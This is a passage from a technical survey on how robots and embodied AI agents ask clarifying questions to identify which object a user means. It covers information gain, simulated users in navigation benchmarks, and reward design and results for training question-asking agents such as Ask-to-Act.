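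Asking about an attribute rules out several candidates at once, but the user has to know the attribute. A robot could divide medicine boxes into patterned and plain, but someone with indigestion may not remember what the box looks like. Liu and Yang's method moved the camera close enough to read the labels, then asked about the medicines by name. Attribute questions also fail when the candidates share every attribute the robot can recognise, as with two identical red cups side by side, so the robot has to point instead.

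An open question, such as "Which cup do you mean?", could identify the cup with one answer. "The green one on the table" provides all 2.32 bits, but "the one I always use" provides none unless the robot knows the user's habits. The robot also cannot calculate the gain in advance without predicting what people will say, which Yang and colleagues list as a weakness of earlier planners. Because users answer unguided questions in any words they like, those planners either ignored everything except yes and no or tried to anticipate words from an entire dictionary. A question that lists the options ("red, white or green?") keeps the answers predictable.

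INGRESS combines two of these approaches by asking the user to confirm one object and accepting an open correction. Its low average of 1.16 questions depended on people volunteering such corrections. Zhang and colleagues also let their experimenter add descriptions, but the experimenter rarely did, so the robot sometimes needed several rounds of yes/no questions.

### Questions written by language models

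Most of these systems fill in a template, a fixed sentence with gaps for words like "red" or "on top". *InViG* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents more than 520,000 images with open-ended dialogues about which object a person means, to train models to ask in less rigid ways. *Towards Unified Interactive Visual Grounding in The Wild* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a single model to hold the dialogue and locate the object. *CLUE* (2026) adds a way of deciding when to ask, based on which parts of the image the model weights most heavily as it processes the instruction.

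Better questions can greatly help a robot that already moves well. In *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (2025), Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues used a vision-language model to detect ambiguity and resolve it through dialogue, which raised the average success rate of real robots from 69.6% to 97.1%.

*Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines asking and movement in one system for a robot arm. A planner, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, handles the dialogue. An executor, a second network, turns the final instruction and the camera images into movements. A small adapter between them adjusts the instruction's internal representation to fit what the camera shows.

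The system has a disambiguation mode and an execution mode. In disambiguation mode, the arm stays still while the planner examines the instruction and the image. If the instruction is ambiguous, the planner produces a special marker and a question, then processes the user's reply on its next pass. Once the instruction is clear, the planner produces a different marker and writes out the full instruction, such as "Pour the water from the red cup onto the plate". It then checks that the target is present and the task is possible. If so, another marker switches the system to execution mode and the arm moves. Otherwise, the planner refuses the task.

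Lin and colleagues trained the two abilities separately:

1. They recorded 410 demonstrations by operating the arm remotely. From the first image of each, a much larger language model wrote ambiguous instructions, one to three rounds of questions and answers, and the resolved instruction. People checked the resulting 1,150 dialogues, and the planner learned from them.
2. They then froze the planner, so that its parameters could no longer change, and trained only the adapter and the executor on the demonstrations.

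With the planner frozen during the second stage, the robot succeeded in 93% of trials of a fruit-moving task. When even part of the planner was allowed to change, it lost its ability to hold a dialogue and the robot failed every trial.

The full test had 11 tasks with 20 trials each. The tasks involved moving a fruit to a plate, pouring from a coloured cup, stacking blocks and dropping a cube through a slot. The robot received ambiguous instructions and succeeded in 82.7% of trials. π0, a model that generates movements but cannot ask questions, succeeded in 79.1% even though it received clear instructions. A system that paired π0 with a planner 36 times larger than the robot's succeeded in 78.2%. These gaps amount to only eight and ten trials out of 220, so they show only that the small planner did about as well as the alternatives. The robot's success rate was nearly the same when Lin and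 colleagues gave it clear instructions, which suggests that most of its failures came from movement. In the cube task, which needed the most precision, it succeeded only half the time.

The system's planner learned what to ask by imitating the larger model's dialogues, and it does not calculate information gain. The tasks gave it few chances to ask a poor question. The pouring task had a red, a green and a white cup, so asking about colour was always enough, whereas in the five-cup kitchen it often would not be. Lin and colleagues measured whether the dialogue found the right target, not how many questions it took.

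### Pointing and saying "that one"

People often point as they speak. If the user gestures towards the table, the robot might give each of the two cups there a probability of 40% and split the remaining 20% between the three on the counter. The entropy falls from 2.32 to 1.84 bits before the robot has asked anything. Asking "Is it on the counter?" would now gain the robot only 0.72 bits, because the gesture has already made the table much more likely, while "What colour is it?" would still gain it 1.29.

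Exophora resolution means working out which object in the surroundings a word like "that" refers to. *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) tackles cases in which the robot can see neither the object nor the user. The robot turns towards the user's voice, estimates the direction of the pointing arm and consults a map of objects it made earlier. It combines three probabilities for each object, based on the user's words, the pointing direction and the choice of demonstrative. (Japanese has separate words for things near the speaker, near the listener and far from both.) GPT-4o then receives the five most likely objects and either picks one or asks a single question.

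The robot identified the right object for 53% of 90 instructions when it could ask a question and 36% when it could not. Asking helped most when the user said only "Bring me that", raising the success rate from 13% to 37%. People in the robot's place got 86% right without asking and 98% after one question, but they may also have followed the speaker's gaze, which the robot did not use.

Part of the problem was that GPT-4o, given an instruction that barely described the object, repeatedly asked what the object was used for. That question can distinguish a cup from a book, but its information gain is zero when the candidates are five cups, because the answer is the same for all of them. A robot could avoid such questions by predicting the answer for each candidate before it asks.

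### When the calculation goes wrong

Entropy measures the robot's uncertainty only about the candidates on its list, so when the target is missing from the list, entropy can fall to zero while the robot is wrong. INVIGORATE failed this way when a user asked for "remote" and meant a black remote control partly hidden at the back. The system gave the black remote a very low score, treated a white one as the only match and picked it up without asking. Oyama and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is common. The five objects that GPT-4o first received did not include the right one for 29% of the instructions, and for 53% of those in which the user had said only "that".

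A robot that mistakes an object's attributes can rule out the target even when it was on the list. Suppose the user wants the white cup, but the light makes it look green to the robot. The robot asks "Is it green?", the user truthfully says no, and the robot rules out the white cup along with the two green ones. If it sets their probabilities to zero, no later answer can raise the white cup's probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the previous probability, and any multiple of zero is zero.

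The usual remedy is to allow for error. Yang and colleagues give each object a probability for every colour instead of a single label, and they treat answers to pointing questions as 99% reliable. Allowing for error also lowers the value of a question. If the answer to "Is it on the counter?" has a 10% chance of not matching the robot's records, the gain drops from 0.97 to 0.51 bits. After a no, each cup on the counter keeps a probability of about 5%, which later answers can still raise. But if the robot sees the white cup as green every time, asking about its colour again will only repeat the mistake.

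The user may also choose words that the robot did not expect. Participants in Shridhar and Hsu's experiments called the same apple "the red object", "the round object" and "fruit". INGRESS handled most of these variations, but not brand names such as "Pepsi" or phrases like "the second can from the right on the top row". If the robot asks what colour the cup is and the user says "the big one", the answer may provide none of the expected 1.52 bits, because the robot has not compared the cups by size.

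The robot's own wording can reduce this problem. In the INGRESS study, about 79% of corrections copied the form of the robot's question. A user who heard "this apple on the bottom right?" would answer "no, the apple on the top left", and a few participants said they would not have used such descriptions on their own. A robot can also learn new words from its users. In *Jointly Improving Parsing and Perception for Natural Language Commands through Human-Robot Dialog*, Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues built a robot that uses its sensors to learn what words like "red" and "heavy" mean. Its clarifying questions also produce training examples that improve its understanding of later commands.

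## Simulating the person who answers

In the tabletop experiments described so far, a person usually sat near the robot and answered its questions. That is practical for 70 or 160 trials, but not for reinforcement learning. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained their cup-fetching agent for 50 million steps in 192 parallel copies of the simulator. If only one step in a hundred were a question and a person took five seconds to answer each one, the answers would take almost 700 hours, and every change to the agent would require another run.

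Tests need simulated users because people's answers vary. Two people may describe the same cup differently, so if each helps a different agent, a gap between the agents' scores could come from the people. A program can answer both agents in the same way, and other researchers can use it to repeat the test.

The designer of a simulated user has to decide what information it has and how much its answers can reveal. If the answers reveal too much, the agent hardly needs to search, but if they are too restricted, the agent gets poor answers even to good questions.

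### Replaying recorded conversations

One way to get realistic answers is to record two people solving the task together. *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (2019) introduced CVDN, a collection of such recordings. Both people receive a hint about an object in a distant room of a simulated house. One moves through the house and asks questions, and the other sees the next few steps of the shortest path and types replies. *Vision-Dialog Navigation by Exploring Cross-modal Memory* (2020) reports that the collection contains 2,050 dialogues and over 7,000 trajectories in 83 houses.

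The main test built on CVDN gives an agent the conversation so far and measures how much closer it gets to the goal. Agents did better when they received more of the conversation. But the agent never asks anything in this test, and if it did, the recorded conversations would have no reply to a new question. Each reply also fits only the place where the human navigator stood, so "Turn left at the sofa" can be wrong for an agent at a different door.

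*RMM* (2020) avoided this problem by training models on the recordings to play both people. The model that answers receives images of the next five steps along the shortest path, so it can answer new questions wherever the agent is. The drawback is that an episode may now fail because the agent asked a poor question or because the answering model described the route badly.

*TEACh* (2021) applied the recording method to household chores. It contains over 3,000 conversations between a Commander, who knows the details of the task, and a Follower, who carries it out in a simulated home. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), there are 12 types of task, from making coffee to preparing breakfast, and an average session has more than 13 messages and 131 Follower actions. Two of TEACh's three benchmarks replay the recordings. In the third, programs play both roles. An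 early attempt paired a trained Follower with a simple Commander that sent the raw text of the next subgoal. It succeeded in almost 0% of episodes, which is too low a rate to show whether an agent's questions were useful.

*DialFRED* (2022) provides 53,000 questions about household tasks, written and answered by people, which researchers can use to train an agent to ask. It also includes a program that answers the agent's own questions during the episode. According to *HELPER-X* (2024), the agent can ask where the next object it needs is, what it looks like, or which direction it is in. Huang, Zhu and colleagues note in *VL-LN Bench* (2025) that DialFRED's scenes are single rooms and that the agent cannot ask whether an object in view is the right one. An agent limited to these categories has little to learn about composing questions, so it mainly has to learn when to ask.

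### Answers prepared in advance

The simulated user in Ramrakhya and colleagues' work answers only yes or no, and the agent may ask only three kinds of question. In the kitchen, an example of each would be "Is it the red cup?", "Is the object on the counter?" and "Is it the large cup?".

Before training starts, a language model receives a written list of the furniture and objects in the scene, along with the details of the target. It writes the sequences of questions that would identify the target, and the training program uses this output to answer the agent. Ramrakhya and colleagues can prepare the answers for every task in advance because the agent can ask only a few kinds of question. Open-ended questions would require a language model to run alongside the simulator for tens of millions of steps, which they considered too slow. They also wanted to judge accurately whether each question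 was useful, which is much harder when the agent can ask anything.

Allowing only yes/no questions changes what the agent can learn. The agent can't try asking "What colour is it?", although starting with that question would cut the average number of questions in the five-cup scene from 2.4 to 1.8. It also never receives a reply like "no, the green one", which many people would give without being asked, so an agent trained this way might ignore the most useful part of a real user's answer.

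### Answering from a picture of the target

In CoIN-Bench, the benchmark that accompanies *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation*, the agent can ask anything in its own words, so answers can't be prepared in advance. Instead, a vision-language model plays the user and answers each question by looking at a sharp picture of the target, which the agent never sees. The benchmark has 1,649 test episodes, with an average of about five distractors in each.

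An earlier simulated user worked from a written description of the target instead. A description can leave out the detail needed to identify the target. In one of the paper's examples, the target is a framed picture that differs from the others in the house because the person in it is shirtless. The description might not mention this, but anyone looking at the image can see it.

The picture also limits what the simulated user can answer. If it shows a green cup and very little of the table, the simulated user cannot say whether the cup is on the table or the counter. The robot needs that detail to choose between two green cups in the kitchen. CoIN-Bench avoids the hardest cases by leaving out targets that look the same as a distractor. A real user may also know things that no picture shows, such as whose cup it is or who used it last.

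Vision-language models also make mistakes about images. The agent in CoIN-Bench checks its own descriptions for invented details, but it adds the user's answers to its list of facts without checking them, so one wrong answer can mislead it for the rest of the episode. If similar models play both the agent and the user, the simulation may also be easier than a conversation with a person. For example, both models may call a blue-green cup "green", whereas a person might call it "blue".

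### Limiting what an answer may reveal

A simulator stores the target's exact location, so a simulated user can easily reveal too much. The benchmark in *Ask When It Pays*, built to test a navigation agent called TANDEM, therefore sorts questions into four types and restricts the answers to each.

| Question type | What the answer draws on | What the answer may say | What the rules forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
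| Appearance | A written description of the target | What the target looks like | Its room, or the way there |
| Region | A map of rooms and objects | The room or area | Any detail of its appearance |
| Route | Views along the first 4 metres of the shortest path, and a map of open floor | Rough directions in words | Coordinates, compass headings, step counts or an exact series of moves |
| Confirmation | The current camera view | Yes or no, with a short reason | A yes, unless the object in question is the target, in front of the agent and within 3 metres |

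A permitted route answer might tell the agent to go past the dining area and look for a room with a desk at the end of the hallway. The agent still has to recognise the dining area and find its own way through. The benchmark separates the types of answer because its scoring applies a different penalty to each. A person describing a cup might add that it is in the kitchen, but here the agent incurs a separate penalty for that information.

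The rules have two weak points. First, a language model writes the answers, and its prompt has fields for the target's appearance, the target's room and the route, so keeping each answer to one type of information depends at least partly on the model following its instructions. Second, after a route answer, the software that controls the agent's movements reports whether the agent is making progress towards the hinted place and whether the target is close enough to stop. A person's spoken directions would not come with this running feedback, so some of the benefit of route questions may come from the feedback instead of the answers.

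Huang and colleagues combine a language model with fixed rules in VL-LN Bench. Their simulated user first sorts a question into one of three types. For a question about the target's attributes, GPT-4o writes an answer from the target's record in the simulator. For a route question, a program:

1. computes the shortest path to the target and keeps the first 4 metres;
2. reduces this to the points where the path bends sharply or enters another room;
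3. links each point to a nearby object;
4. turns the result into a sentence, such as "when you reach the brown table, turn right".

For a question like "Is this the right computer?", the answer is yes if the target is in the centre of the agent's view and within 3 metres. As described, this rule checks only where the target is, not which object the agent means. If the target is a white cup that meets both conditions and a red cup is beside it, an agent that asks "Is it this one?" about the red cup would be told yes. The confirmation rule in *Ask When It Pays* avoids this by also checking which object the question is about.

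### What an agent learned from VL-LN Bench

Huang and colleagues also used their simulated user to produce 41,891 training trajectories, set in 90 buildings and containing 95,559 questions with answers. A scripted explorer with perfect object recognition moved through each building and asked questions at fixed moments, regardless of whether an answer would help. It asked about a random attribute at the start, asked for the route when it chose the direction that led to the target, and asked for confirmation when it saw an object of the right category.

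The researchers trained one agent on trajectories with dialogue and a similar one without. They tested both on 500 episodes in which the instruction named only a category, such as "Search for the chair". The agent that could ask succeeded in 20.2% of episodes and the other in 14.2%. When the instruction described the target in full, the figures were 25.0% and 22.4%.

The agent also succeeded more often when it could ask more questions. When Huang and colleagues did not allow the dialogue agent to ask anything, it succeeded in 15.4% of the episodes with short instructions. Allowing one question raised this only to 15.8%, because the agent usually used it to ask about an attribute. The success rate was 18.6% with a limit of two questions and 20.2% with a limit of five. Even with a limit of five, the agent asked only 1.76 questions on average. Huang and colleagues suspect that it learned this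 from the training data, where a typical trajectory has one or two questions.

The failures suggest that the agent benefited more from directions than from clarification. With dialogue, the number of episodes in which it never got near the target fell by 20%, from 89 to 71, while the number in which it stopped at the wrong object of the right category fell by only 9%, from 159 to 145. The agent would probably have gained less from a user who could describe the target but not the route. Part of the six-point improvement therefore depends on how much the designers let the simulated user say.

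### A user who gets tired

Most of these simulated users are as helpful on the tenth question as on the first. *ESearch-R1* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses one that becomes less helpful. In its benchmark, ESearch-Bench, an instruction such as "Find the cup" could refer to any of two to five objects. The simulated user answers the first question in detail, for example "It's the red one near the sink", but after that the probability of a useful answer falls exponentially with the number of questions.

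An exponential fall means that each question multiplies the probability of a useful answer by the same factor. If the factor were 0.8, the first four questions would have a 100%, 80%, 64% and 51% chance of a useful answer. A robot that pointed at the five cups in turn might need all four questions, while one that began with "Which cup do you mean?" could hear "the green one on the table" on its first question, when a useful answer was certain. The design therefore rewards agents for asking the most informative question first.

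Zhou and colleagues chose the shape of this decline to represent fatigue. The decline depends only on how many questions the agent has asked, so a quick yes/no question tires the simulated user as much as a request for a full description. Real users react in more varied ways. One of Fong and colleagues' volunteers set a very high temperature limit to avoid more questions, which was worse for the robot than no answer because it looked like a normal one. Zhou and colleagues also penalize the agent more for each successive question, so a late question brings both a larger penalty and a poorer answer.

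### Comparisons with real people

*Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* compares the simulated user in CoIN-Bench with 20 volunteers, who each took part in two episodes. The agent succeeded in 17 of 40 episodes (42.5%) with the volunteers and in 17 of 40 with the simulated user. In successful episodes, it asked the volunteers an average of 1.29 questions and the simulated user 1.10. The paper concludes that the simulation is reliable.

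Forty episodes are too few to establish this. A rate of 42.5% means 17 successes, with a standard error of √(0.425 × 0.575 / 40), or about 7.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so each true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 58%. If the two sets of results were independent, the margin on the difference between them would be about 22 points. Using the same episodes for both kinds of user can narrow that margin by an amount that depends on how often their outcomes agreed. The identical rates are encouraging, but the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of ten points.

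The volunteers also had an easier job than someone at home would. They had a picture of the target in front of them, as the vision-language model did, and the researchers encouraged them to answer truthfully. Someone at home would have to remember what the object looks like, and might be cooking at the same time. The volunteers were between 20 and 40 years old and had technical backgrounds. The researchers also chose episodes in which the agent was able to detect the target, which helps explain why its success rate was so much higher than the 7% to 14% it reached on the full benchmark. The study mainly tested whether a model can answer questions about a picture roughly as well as a person can.

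In a more revealing comparison on 100 episodes, Huang and colleagues used either a person or their trained agent to search, and either a person or the simulated user to answer.

| Who searched | Who answered | Success rate | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 93% | 2.04 |
| Person | Simulated user | 91% | 9.72 |
| Trained agent | Person | 16% | 1.54 |
| Trained agent | Simulated user | 17% | 1.66 |

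Success rates with the simulated user and with a human partner were within two points of each other, but people asked the simulated user almost five times as many questions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the simulated user's inability to answer some of the questions and to people's tendency to ask for extra confirmation when they know they are talking to an AI system. For research on the cost of asking, this difference matters more than the gap in success, because the simulation might greatly overstate how many questions a person would need to ask a human partner.

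The trained agent's results barely changed with the kind of user. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent asked few questions and had learned them from a script written for this same simulated user. It also failed more than 80% of the time, mostly for reasons such as not recognising the target. A better agent that asked more varied questions, as people did, would be more likely to run into the simulated user's limits.

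Studies of text-only assistants have found larger problems. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks for an online shop. The simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Because the error changes direction, a fixed adjustment cannot correct it. The simulated users were also a poorer match for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other groups, a difference that an average over all users would hide.

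*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) takes its title from the robotics term for the difference between a simulator and the real world. It compares how simulated users and people write, give out information, handle clarification and react to errors. It then combines these four comparisons with two measures of how users judge the result to give a score from 0 to 100. A simulated user for a robot would also need to match people in other ways, such as how they point and how long they take to reply.

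### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users most often leave out wrong answers. Suppose a real user answers one question in ten wrongly, and the robot asks about colour and then, if necessary, location. When the user wants the white cup, the robot brings it 90% of the time, because identifying it takes one answer. For each of the other four cups, which take two answers, the figure is 81%. The average across the five cups is about 83%. With a simulated user who is always right, the same robot would bring the right cup every time.

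Training with a simulated user who always answers correctly also discourages the robot from checking. Once the robot knows that the cup is green and on the table, it learns nothing new by asking "This one?" If questions are penalized, reinforcement learning will train the robot to skip this one. With real people, though, asking it could catch many of the mistakes.

Researchers can add random errors to a simulated user, but people's errors are not random. In one of the human pairs that Huang and colleagues tested, the searcher asked whether the stairs were straight ahead, and the answerer said yes. Both were honest and attentive, but more than one staircase was in view and the two people had different ones in mind, so the searcher stopped at the wrong one. A simulated user that looks up the target by its number in the simulator's records does not make this kind of mistake.

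Simulated users also rarely give vague answers or refuse to answer. A program that reads out recorded attributes will not say "the nice one" or "the one I always use", as a person might. A person who says "just pick one" may mean that any cup will do, in which case the robot should stop asking. A robot that has never encountered this reply might treat it as a failed question and ask again.

In CoIN-Bench and VL-LN Bench, asking is a single action, like a short move forward, and the agent has the reply before its next decision. A real person might take a minute to respond or might have left the room. The robot could use that minute to look at the table, but an agent that always gets an immediate reply has no reason to learn this.

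Finally, these benchmarks fix the target before the episode begins, so the user never changes their mind. Suppose the user asks for a green cup, sees that both green cups are dirty and says, "The white one, then." A robot that has already ruled out the white cup may treat the new request as a contradiction. It would need to keep track of when the user said each thing and recognise that a true answer can later become out of date.

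## Training an agent to act and to ask

An agent can practise with a simulated user for millions of steps, but it still has to learn which questions are worth asking. This is hard to learn by trial and error because the benefit of a question comes late. If a robot asks "Is it the red cup?", it is rewarded only when it delivers the right cup, and by then it has taken many other actions that could explain the success.

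Ramrakhya and colleagues, who designed the task with the five cups, addressed this by rewarding useful questions as soon as the agent asks them. The figures below come from the first version of their paper (April 2025), whose abstract reports a lead of 19.1 to 40.3 percentage points over other methods. A revision from October 2025 adds tasks with several objects and reports a smaller lead of 10.4 to 16.5 points.

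### The Ask-to-Act task

In the Ask-to-Act task, a simulated robot starts at a random place in a home it has never seen. It receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", and it succeeds only if the cup the user had in mind ends up there. The robot has one colour camera and can sense how it has moved and whether it is holding something, but it has no list of where the objects are.

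The homes come from a set of 83 simulated scenes, 63 for training and 20 for testing. The candidates in a scene can differ in five ways:

| What tells the candidates apart | Example |
|---|---|
| Appearance | A blue, a white and an orange shoe |
| Location | Red cups on a light table, a dark table and the kitchen counter |
| Size | A large and a small red bowl |
| Appearance and location | The five cups |
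| Appearance or location, together with size | Blue and white shoes, large and small, on a cabinet and a sofa |

Both tests take place in new homes. "Unseen scenes" uses familiar kinds of task, while "Unseen tasks" requires more questions than the agent ever needed in training. For example, the agent trained with two candidates that differed only in appearance, but in this test it faces three or four.

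### Choosing between a skill and a question

At each step, the agent either uses one of 116 ready-made skills, such as going to the coffee table or picking up an apple, or asks a question. The simulator carries out the skills, so the robot never fails to grasp an object. Ramrakhya and colleagues chose this design because learning every small movement would take tens of thousands of steps per task. The results therefore measure the agent's decisions, and a real robot would also make movement errors.

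The policy is a 0.5-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model. It is small by current standards and was chosen because computing power was limited. The model receives the instruction, its past images and actions, and the user's answers. Normally it would turn each image into 729 tokens, the units in which such models process text and pictures, so 32 images would take up more than 23,000 tokens. An added network compresses each image to four tokens, or 128 for all 32, which lets the agent remember a cup it saw many steps ago.

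The model writes its next action as text, one token at a time. "Pick red bowl" takes three tokens, and a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens allows about 3.5 quadrillion sequences of that length, almost all of them meaningless. An agent learning by trial and error would spend its training producing gibberish. Ramrakhya and colleagues prevent this with constrained decoding. Before the model chooses each token, a program blocks every token that could not continue a valid action. After "pick", for example, the model can only name an object.

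Questions raise a further problem because they are longer than commands. A language model assigns a probability to each token, and the probability of a whole action is the product of these. Suppose the model gives every token a probability of 0.8. A three-token command then has a probability of 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, and a nine-token question has 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13. The agent would seem almost four times less inclined to ask than to act, purely because the question has more words. The remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them:

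log P(action) = (1/m) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ)

Here m is the number of tokens in the action. The command and the question now both score 0.8. Ramrakhya and colleagues found that this made training more stable.

### The reward, term by term

After each step, the agent receives this reward:

reward = 10 × (task completed) + 2.5 × (subgoal reached) + r × (useful question) − 0.05 × (question over budget) − 0.01

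Each bracket is 1 if the event happened at that step and 0 otherwise. The final 0.01 is a penalty for every step, to discourage unnecessary steps. The value of r depends on K, the minimum number of questions the task requires. Useful questions share a total of 1 point, so each is worth 0.5 if the task requires two and 0.33 if it requires three. Once the agent has asked K useful questions, further ones add nothing to the reward. The question budget is also K unless the experimenters raise it.

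A program can easily check whether the cup is on the coffee table, but it is much harder to write rules that judge whether a question was useful. Ramrakhya and colleagues used Llama 3 for this. Before training, the language model writes sequences of questions to prepare the simulated user's answers, and these sequences also determine which questions count as useful. It also lists the subgoals.

If the user wants the green cup on the table, the sequences might include "Is it the green cup?" followed by "Is it on the table?", and the same two questions in reverse order. A question's usefulness depends on the scene and on earlier answers. In an example from the paper, four cups of different colours stand on one table and the user has said that the target is not the red one. Asking about the blue or the yellow cup earns a reward, but asking "Is it on the table?" earns nothing, since all the cups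 are there and the information gain is zero.

For the same green cup, the subgoals would be to find the cups, pick up the right one, go to the coffee table and put the cup down. An agent that does this in 30 steps with two useful questions earns 10 for the subgoals, 10 for completing the task and 1 for the questions, minus 0.3 for the steps, for a total of 20.7. Questions account for less than 5% of what the agent can earn, but they matter more than that share suggests because the agent gets the reward for a question as soon as it asks.

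The method's rewards depend on the language model's judgement. Ramrakhya and colleagues expect these rewards to be less accurate for open-ended questions, and they do not establish how accurate the rewards have to be.

### Measuring success and restraint

Success rate alone would favour an agent that asks about everything. The paper therefore adds an ambiguity-resolution efficiency score, or ARS:

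ARS = success / (1 + |relevant − K| + irrelevant)

Success is 1 or 0, and "relevant" and "irrelevant" are the numbers of relevant and irrelevant questions the agent asked. If K is 2, an agent that asks two relevant questions and brings the right cup scores 1. If it also asks an irrelevant question, it scores 0.5. An agent that asks only one relevant question and then guesses correctly also scores 0.5, because a missing question lowers the score as much as an unnecessary one. An agent that brings the wrong cup scores 0, regardless of what it asked.

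The question ratio is the total number of questions divided by K, so 1 is the minimum and 2 means the agent asked twice as many questions as necessary.

### How the trained agent compared

Ramrakhya and colleagues compared their agent with four versions of GPT-4o, which they prompted but did not train, and with a copy of the small model trained to imitate example episodes. In each cell below, the first figure is for unseen scenes and the second is for unseen tasks.

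| Agent | What it knows about the scene | Success rate (%) | ARS (%) | Question ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Complete written list | 56.1 / 47.3 | 50.5 / 37.4 | 3.2 / 2.3 |
| GPT-4o with a worked example | Complete written list | 96.2 / 94.7 | 49.7 / 35.6 | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| GPT-4o with a worked example | Written list of what it has found | 61.8 / 49.2 | 46.9 / 32.2 | 3.2 / 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | Camera images and written history | 25.2 / 19.8 | 20.1 / 12.5 | 1.9 / 1.1 |
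| Small model, imitation | Camera images | 48.2 / 34.1 | 46.9 / 26.1 | 1.5 / 0.8 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | Camera images | 89.8 / 65.2 | 63.2 / 32.4 | 2.6 / 2.5 |

GPT-4o solved nearly every task when it had a complete list of the objects and an example to follow, so working out which cup the user means is fairly easy once the robot knows about every cup. When GPT-4o had to explore to find the objects, its success rate fell by 34 points in unseen scenes and 45 in unseen tasks, even though it still received an error-free written description of whatever it found.

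The small model trained by reinforcement learning did far better than any other agent that had to explore. It beat the exploring GPT-4o by 28 points in unseen scenes and 16 in unseen tasks. It beat the imitation-trained agent by 41.6 and 31.1 points, the comparison that Ramrakhya and colleagues put first on their project page. Neither pair of figures matches the 19.1 and 40.3 points in the abstract. GPT-4o had no training on the task, so the result shows how much practice in the simulator helps but is poor evidence that small models are better at asking.

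On unseen tasks, the trained agent's success rate fell by almost 25 points, while GPT-4o with the complete list lost less than two. The trained agent's efficiency on these tasks was about the same as that of the exploring GPT-4o, at 32.4% against 32.2%. It had learned to handle only about as much ambiguity as it met in training, and would still have trouble in a kitchen with more cups than usual.

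### What happens without questions or without the full reward

Separate experiments changed the agent's training. For comparison, the first row shows a program that picks a candidate at random and then fetches it without error.

| Training | Success, unseen scenes (%) | Success, unseen tasks (%) | Question ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: random candidate, perfect fetching | 37.3 | 23.7 | – |
| Full reward, but no questions allowed | 33.7 | 22.4 | 0 / 0 |
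| Reward for success only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Reward for subgoals | 34.9 | 16.5 | 3.8 / 2.9 |
| Full reward | 89.8 | 65.2 | 2.6 / 2.5 |

The agent that could not ask did about as well as chance, which rules out the possibility that the main result arose because something in the images or the layout gives the target away. The agent also nearly matched a program that never fails to find or carry objects, which shows that it had learned to do both almost perfectly but did not know the user's preference. Chance is fairly high in these tests. A robot guessing among two or three objects would be right 37.3% of the time, whereas a guess among the five cups would be right 20% of the time.

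The paper reports an efficiency score (ARS) of 25.7% in unseen scenes for an agent that asks nothing. If every task requires at least one question, the paper's formula limits that score to half the agent's success rate, or 16.9%. Either some tasks require no question or the score was calculated differently from the published definition, so small differences in ARS deserve little weight.

### Why one agent asked too little and the other too much

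The imitation-trained agent learned from about 40,000 example episodes, which a scripted expert produced as follows:

1. The expert explores the home until it has seen all the furniture, and writes down what it found.
2. A language model that knows the target reads this list and writes the questions that identify it.
3. A planning program fetches the object.
4. The episode goes into the training data only if it succeeded.

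In unseen tasks, the agent trained on these episodes asked only 0.8 times the minimum number of questions. Ramrakhya and colleagues suggest that asking too few questions may explain its lower success rate, but they did not test the cause. The agent probably learned to ask too few from its examples, which come from training tasks that require fewer questions. An agent that copies the usual number will stop too early when there are more candidates. The agent in VL-LN Bench may ask few questions for the same reason.

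The expert's knowledge of the target may have made matters worse. A language model that has been told the target is green can immediately ask "Is it the green cup?" and get a yes. A robot without that information may get two noes first, and the examples might contain few cases that show what to do next. Imitation also doesn't penalize the agent for bringing the wrong cup, because it trains the agent only to reproduce the expert's next action.

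In unseen scenes, though, the same agent was not reluctant to ask, and it asked 1.5 times the minimum number of questions. Its efficiency score was almost as high as its success rate, so nearly all its successful episodes had exactly the right number of questions. The extra questions must have been mostly in episodes that failed.

Reinforcement learning produced the opposite habit because the reward penalized extra questions so lightly. Suppose the agent has used up its question budget and is still unsure which cup to take. The right cup earns 17.5 points: 2.5 each for picking it up, going to the coffee table and putting it down, and 10 for completing the task. If the agent asks another question, it loses 0.05 points for exceeding the budget and 0.01 for the extra step. The question also delays the later rewards, which training discounts by 1% per step, a loss of at most 0.175. Assuming a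 wrong cup earns nothing, the question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by little more than one percentage point. Under the rewards in Whitney and colleagues' tabletop study, it would have to raise that chance by about 27 percentage points.

A ratio of 2.6 still overstates how wasteful the agent was, because even an ideal agent would probably exceed 1. The language model that wrote the question sequences knew the target, so K is likely to be the number of questions a lucky agent would need, which is one for the white cup ("Is it the white cup?") and two for each of the others. An agent that doesn't know the target would need 2.4 questions on average, even with the best series of yes/no questions from the five-cup example, and its ratio would be 1.4. GPT-4o also asked about twice the minimum when it had the complete list and an example to follow.

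The agent still clearly asked too many questions in some episodes. Ramrakhya and colleagues plotted success against the number of questions asked, on an axis that runs to 15 for the reinforcement-learning agent. Success fell as the number of questions rose from one to ten, then recovered between ten and 15. They interpret the recovery as a sign that very persistent questioning eventually resolves the ambiguity. Harder tasks require more questions, so the initial fall does not mean that asking questions lowers success. But an agent that pointed at the five cups in turn would never need more than four questions, and few people would put up with ten.

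### Changing the question budget

Some users would accept more mistakes for fewer interruptions, and others would prefer the reverse. To see whether training could produce both kinds of agent, Ramrakhya and colleagues trained separate policies with budgets of K, K + 1, K + 2 and K + 4 questions. Only questions beyond the budget incurred a penalty, and the reward for useful questions was the same for every budget.

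Success and the question ratio both rose with the budget. Part of the extra success may come from double-checking or from questions that make up for a cup the agent overlooked, though the experiment does not separate these effects.

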